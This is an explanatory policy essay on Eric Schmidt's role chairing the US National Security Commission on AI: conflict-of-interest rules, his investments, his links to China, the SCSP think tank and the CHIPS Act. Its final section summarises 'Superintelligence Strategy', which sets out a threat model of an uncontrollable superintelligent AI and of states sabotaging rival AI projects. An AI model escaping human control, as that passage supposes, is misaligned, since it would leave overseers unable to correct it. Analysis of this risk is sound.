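The proposed National AI Research Resource would give researchers computing power and data that they could not afford. It is a good test of the charge because it could either weaken the large companies or bring them revenue. Work told the House Armed Services Committee in September 2020 that AI research had "haves and have-nots", and that the haves were mostly in the private sector. Schmidt told the March 2021 hearing that the country needed more than "the top five companies" to have the means to innovate.

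But if the government rents the computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, a programme to spread computing power also sends those companies public money and trains young researchers on their systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and another group, Data & Society, made this objection in October 2021, arguing that the resource was likely to entrench the large companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce.

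The defence law for 2021 created a task force to design the resource. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide the money, so in January 2024 the National Science Foundation started a pilot with other federal agencies and about 25 outside partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft contributed $20 million of cloud credits and Nvidia about $30 million of computing and software. A bill to make the resource permanent failed to pass in that Congress, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Later that year the foundation invited proposals for a centre to run the resource, but no law had yet made the resource permanent.

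So far the companies have given more to the resource than they could have earned from it, though their donations may well bring them customers later. Even if Amazon had won the whole contract for the $2.6 billion, six-year programme, it would have added little to the sales of its cloud division, which exceeded $90 billion in 2023. Dependence on a few suppliers is a stronger reason for concern than profit.

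### What Congress wanted

The commission's defenders reply that Congress asked for this advice. When Stefanik introduced her bill for an AI commission in 2018, she wanted it to examine American competitiveness as well as national security. Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state, did not need Schmidt to persuade him to join a race. At both hearings he asked why the United States did not declare that it would lead the world in AI by 2029, a year before China's target date.

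Concern about China was also bipartisan and did not depend on the commission. Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, cited China's own 2017 plan to lead in AI by 2030, and Glenn Grothman, a Republican, spoke of a "new global arms race". The commission's proposal that the Pentagon spend 3.4% of its budget on science and technology matched the advice of a House task force that the Democrat Seth Moulton had co-led. Because that advice came from elected politicians without cloud businesses, it is useful evidence about what a different commission would have recommended.

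The third reply is that legislators were free to refuse, and they did refuse some of the most expensive and most contentious proposals. The first batch of recommendations, mostly on the workforce, did better, with 13 provisions in the final defence law for 2021, two more than in the House version. But the commission made it easy to agree by supplying draft legislation and executive orders with its advice, as it explained in its final report. This meant that busy legislators would be starting from the commission's text. Lynch was grateful for the drafts and told the March hearing that "it's all worked out, pretty much".

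Members of Congress also asked few questions about who had written the report. Of the 15 who questioned the commissioners in March 2021, only DeSaulnier and Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican, raised the power of large technology companies. Foxx told Schmidt that he was "most comfortable with monopolies" and attacked a plan for sharing the military's radio spectrum, which she said would benefit Alphabet. Schmidt answered that the final report did not propose this and that Alphabet was not currently a beneficiary. He added that he no longer worked at Alphabet but had "a large stock position" in it.

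Nobody asked how the members from companies with cloud businesses had handled the chapters from which Moore and Horvitz abstained. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about conflicts of interest, but only those of engineers who might join a proposed part-time reserve corps while working for defence companies. Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner, replied that there should be a vetting process and that the partnership with industry was "worth some of the risks".

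## Schmidt's investments and the private project that followed

The "large stock position" that Schmidt mentioned to Foxx was worth about $5.3 billion in June 2022, according to The Wire China. He also had interests in much smaller companies that sold AI to the government or hoped to. He held these interests while chairing the commission, and the rules on doing so required less than the criticism of him often implies.

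### What the ethics rules required

The commissioners were special government employees, who work for the government part of the time and may keep an outside job and income. A criminal statute bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. In a letter about Schmidt, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) gave the penalties as up to five years in prison or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each breach. The statute also covers the financial interests of a spouse and of any organisation they serve as a director or trustee, so a seat on a company's board can matter as much as shares in it.

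Federal ethics regulations define a "particular matter" as a decision focused on specific people or companies, or on a distinct class of them. A decision to give one start-up a contract would qualify. Advice that the whole government should spend $40 billion a year on AI research probably would not, because it affects universities, agencies and thousands of businesses. Schmidt could therefore probably argue lawfully for a policy that made his portfolio more valuable, but this does not answer the complaint that the commission's chair had a stake in its advice.

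Members of Pentagon advisory committees report their finances and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that may affect anything they have listed. EPIC (2021) noted that these financial forms are usually a dozen pages at most, while Schmidt's was 38. Winters added that Schmidt's form was far longer than the other commissioners' and that the commission withheld all of it.

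The form's length mostly reflects how much Schmidt owned and, if anything, suggests that he reported a lot. But every page has been withheld, so nobody outside the government can check whether the form named a given company, when he added it, or what he promised to stay out of. A spokesperson for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the private body that Schmidt later founded, told The Wire China that the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts and would recuse themselves if they believed they had a conflict. No published record shows whether Schmidt ever recused himself.

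### What he owned, and when

Accounts of Schmidt's wealth often combine his own money with other people's. Warren cited more than $2 billion that he "and his business partners" had put into AI companies. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation of September 2023, reported that his venture funds, or funds in which he had only a stake, had invested in at least 57 AI start-ups. Seven of the 57 had won government contracts or support. The table separates the main holdings by owner and compares their dates with those of the commission, which worked from March 2019 to October 2021.

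| Holding | Who held it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Schmidt | Before, during and after; he also advised the company until 2020 |
| Beacon, freight logistics | Schmidt | During |
| Abacus.AI, AI software for businesses | Schmidt | During; he joined its first funding round in June 2019 |
| Rebellion Defense, military AI software | Innovation Endeavors, a venture firm he co-founded | During; the company began in 2019 |
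| Duality Technologies, analysis of encrypted data | Innovation Endeavors | During; it won Pentagon research contracts while he was chair |
| Fund feeding Hillhouse, a Chinese investment firm | A Schmidt foundation | During; bought in 2019 |
| Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and other chip makers | Another Schmidt foundation | Reported in 2023; purchase dates not established |
| Sandbox AQ, AI and quantum software | Schmidt | After; he became chairman in 2022 |

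Rebellion Defense is the most awkward of these holdings, because the commission urged the Pentagon to buy more commercial AI and the company's business was selling it. Winters described Schmidt himself as an early and substantial investor, while Warren attributed the investment to Innovation Endeavors. By June 2022 he was also on the company's board. Press reports had made his link to the company public by January 2021, two months before the commission's final report.

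Warren repeated a report that the Air Force had selected Rebellion to receive up to $950 million for work on a battle management system, but the Air Force gave dozens of companies the right to compete for orders under the same ceiling. The Wire China found one Air Force contract with Rebellion in 2021, worth $1.5 million.

Beacon is a weaker example. It used AI to manage freight, and Warren acknowledged that Schmidt had disclosed the investment to the government. Schmidt's website, *About Eric*, dates his chairmanship of Sandbox AQ to 2022, so that company could not have created a conflict while he chaired the commission unless he was already planning to invest.

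Schmidt was open about his position at Google. At a conference the commission hosted in 2019, he introduced a Pentagon general and a Google executive by saying "I work with, and for, both of them". The audience laughed, and he said he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest.

The Wire China found no evidence that the government had given special treatment to any company Schmidt had invested in. His spokesperson told the magazine that he was among the executives who "follow all conflict of interest rules". The most specific complaint about steering business concerns an earlier body, the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. Schmidt chaired it from 2016 to 2020. Roma Laster, an official who handled the board's conflicts of interest, objected when Schmidt, after hearing that a project used Amazon's cloud, asked whether the team had considered another provider.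 Laster worried that he was hinting at Google, though the question is also an ordinary one for a technologist to ask. Schmidt declined to comment on the report.

### Warren's questions to the Pentagon

Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent her letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on 13 December 2022. Drawing on press reports, she wrote that Schmidt's investments and the lack of public disclosure created "the appearance" that advisory boards were a tool for profiteering. She asked ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received a waiver from the ethics rules, whether officials had asked any member to sell investments, and whether the Pentagon knew what Innovation Endeavors owned. She wanted answers by 17 January 2023.

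No reply from the Pentagon is publicly known. That July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) listed the letter among her earlier actions but did not mention a reply. The Pentagon may have been unable to answer everything, because Schmidt had filed his form with the commission itself.

The Pentagon did answer a similar letter that Warren (2023) sent in July 2023 about two part-time advisers to the Office of Strategic Capital, which steers private investment towards military technology. One adviser still worked for a consultancy with defence clients and the other for a venture capital firm. The Pentagon replied that the two did legal and market research and worked on internal policy, but took no part in matters affecting outside companies' finances. It therefore saw no need for waivers or divestment. In September Warren (2023) called this interpretation of the rules "overly narrow",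 since advisers who help to write selection criteria influence which companies get money.

The Pentagon's reading would probably clear Schmidt of most of what critics allege, but Warren's would not. Her proposed Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act would require agencies to publish ethics and recusal information about advisory committee members, but Congress has not passed it. No court, inspector general or ethics office has publicly found that Schmidt broke a rule, and none has publicly examined the form and cleared him.

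### The Chinese fund and the trip to Beijing

In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, published two findings that concern China. The first was that the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a non-profit that the couple control, had invested nearly $17 million in Gaoling Feeder Ltd in 2019, according to tax filings. Gaoling is a feeder fund, which passes investors' money to a larger fund, in this case one run by Hillhouse. The larger fund's holdings include the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Baidu. Hillhouse had also led a $55 million investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition software China's police ministry uses.

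This investment fits badly with the claim that Schmidt exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit, though at first sight it makes him look like a hypocrite for warning about Chinese AI while investing in it. The commission recommended export controls, which would hurt Chinese AI companies, and its final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" when describing the competition. Someone who wanted to make money from American fear of China would do better to invest only in American companies. The stake was worth about a third of 1% of the value of his Alphabet shares, and any return would go to a foundation.

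The investment is consistent with sincere alarm, since someone who expects Chinese AI companies to succeed has reason both to invest in them and to worry about them. It weakens Schmidt's moral argument more, because he was warning that China would use AI for an "autocratic agenda" while his foundation invested through a firm that had backed police surveillance. He may not have known about Yitu, since investors in a feeder fund do not normally choose its holdings, but the foundation still had more than $16 million in the fund in its latest filing before the group's report.

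The second finding is closer to a possible breach. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic venture, emailed the official account of one of the commission's research directors. The employee copied Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, and asked for help with meetings on AI that Schmidt might hold "in a personal capacity" in China that November. The research director, whose name the government redacted, replied the same day that they would be "happy to help out". The employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing.

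Schmidt flew to China on 19 November and left on the 24th, two days later than he had told the commission's staff. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invested in AI start-ups, and spoke at an event with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a Chinese university's summary, he told Fu that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

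Under Justice Department guidance, special government employees may not ask subordinates to spend official time on unofficial work, or use public office for private gain. The emails do not establish that Schmidt did either. They do not show whom the commission's staff recommended, whether any government employee completed the tasks, or whether Schmidt knew about the request. The purpose of the trip is also unclear from the emails. "In a personal capacity" could mean private business, or that he would not be speaking for the US government. The chair of an AI commission had good official reasons to meet these people, but if the meetings were official, it is odd that his private office was assigning the work. SCSP declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

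### From the commission to SCSP

The Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) announced its launch on 5 October 2021, four days after the commission closed. Its stated purpose was to recommend ways to strengthen American competitiveness as AI and other new technologies changed security, the economy and society. Schmidt chaired it, and the foundation that had invested in the Hillhouse feeder fund financed it. The Tech Transparency Project pointed out that Chinese AI companies might therefore be indirectly funding a think tank that warned about them, though a $16 million investment in one fund is a weak reason to suspect influence.

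The continuity with the commission was deliberate. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the team behind the final report would continue with Schmidt's backing. Bajraktari became chief executive. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission, joined the board. About a dozen staff moved across. They were roughly a quarter of the 44 people on NSCAI's *Staff List*, which excludes interns and outside contributors, but they included much of the senior management. One of them, Angela Ponmakha, had been the commission's designated federal officer, the official responsible under FACA for overseeing a committee's meetings.

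Former officials often join think tanks, and keeping an experienced team together is a sensible use of a rich man's money. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology policy institute and has advised SCSP, told The Wire China that Schmidt "could be spending his money on a yacht". But SCSP, as a private foundation's project, does not have to follow the open-government laws that the commission reluctantly followed. It can meet in private, and the public has no right to request its emails.

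Other staff went into government, and Schmidt spoke frankly about this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023) records an event that the foundation co-sponsored with SCSP, where Schmidt described meeting officials at the State Department and finding Seth Center, a former adviser to the commission, among them. He said people who leave a commission for government "are your emissaries", and compared this to the business rule that a company is likely to buy from you if you can put your person inside it.

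Warren quoted the remark as an example of influence-peddling. In context, Schmidt was explaining how a commission gets its recommendations adopted, not how to sell a product. The former director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission immediately agreed with him and said that 23 of that commission's roughly 25 long-term staff had gone into government. Still, Schmidt himself made the comparison with sales, and it describes fairly well what critics mean by lobbying in the everyday sense.

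SCSP has kept to the commission's themes while adding other technologies. According to Winters, a 2022 SCSP blog post attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". In March 2025 SCSP recommended a national robotics strategy to the new administration, and in April it held a summit on AI and biotechnology with another congressional commission. The Milken Institute's 2026 profile *Eric Schmidt* still lists SCSP among Schmidt's main projects, alongside running Relativity Space, a rocket company for which the US government is an obvious customer.

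### The CHIPS and Science Act

Schmidt's part in this law began while he was chair. In April 2019 Senator Chuck Schumer sent him a draft plan to spend $100 billion over five years on AI, semiconductors and eight other fields. Schumer asked for Schmidt's thoughts and signed himself "Your friend, Chuck". On 12 May Schmidt asked Bajraktari for a written response, and Bajraktari offered to have it ready the next day. Schmidt replied, "Lets see if we can help them" with priorities. The exchange is among the emails that EPIC obtained, in Schmidt and Bajraktari (2019), *Request for the extension of the Commission's mandate*.

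Advising Congress was the commission's job, so the staff could properly help with the draft. The readable parts of the emails contain no request on behalf of Google or any company Schmidt had invested in, though the commission blacked out many passages. But the draft reached Schmidt through his private office and a personal friendship, and few outsiders would have had such an early say in a large spending bill. Schmidt has also given more than $3 million to a political committee affiliated with Schumer.

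According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (2023), Schumer later said publicly that he had received Schmidt's input. Schumer introduced the plan in 2020 as the Endless Frontier Act, and parts of it became law in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Schmidt campaigned for the bill. He wrote to President Biden in April 2021, said that July that the commission had "played a big role" in getting it through the Senate, and defended it in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2022 without mentioning his financial interests.

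Schmidt did hold those interests, though their size is unclear. The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in several chip companies, including TSMC and Micron, both major recipients of funding under the law. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm Schmidt founded, held nearly a million shares in Navitas, another chip maker. Less than three weeks after Biden signed the law, a company Schmidt chaired joined a $4 million investment in a semiconductor start-up. His spokesperson said that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

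The group's most troubling evidence concerns America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investment fund that received some of its first money from Schmidt. On 4 August 2021, while still a member of the commission, Gilman Louie discussed the plan for the fund with Chris McGuire, a White House official who had previously worked for the commission. A Schmidt Futures employee incorporated the fund on 1 September, and Louie became its head. The fund hoped for $100 million in government contracts by the end of 2023, and paid a law firm at least $140,000 for lobbying in 2022.

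The fund said that it had not lobbied for the CHIPS Act and, in 2023, that it had neither applied for nor received money under the act. It also said that Schmidt had no role in its investment decisions. Even so, a sitting commissioner was preparing a fund that wanted government money for the technologies the commission had told the government to support. Schmidt personally and the fund did most of the campaigning for the law, and SCSP played a smaller part. One of SCSP's advisers spoke at an event supporting the bill, and a board member, Michèle Flournoy, signed a letter to Congress with Schmidt.

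### Schmidt's later views on an AI race

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They opposed a US crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In November 2024 another congressional commission had called for something close to this, a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AI that would match or exceed human abilities.

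"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that if the United States seemed close to superintelligence, China would fear either permanent American dominance or an AI that nobody could control. China could then sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. The United States could do the same to China. The paper argued that this mutual threat could deter both countries from a reckless bid for control, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

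Someone who only wanted to sell the government more AI would be unlikely to campaign against the largest AI project on offer. But Schmidt still supported competition. The paper also urged the United States to make AI chips at home and secure its supply of drones, and he had an interest in drones by then. In July 2025 his company Swift Beat agreed to make them for Ukraine. That August he and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to practical use. This was close to what the commission had said about adoption in 2021, which suggests that his views on China have been fairly stable regardless of what he owned.
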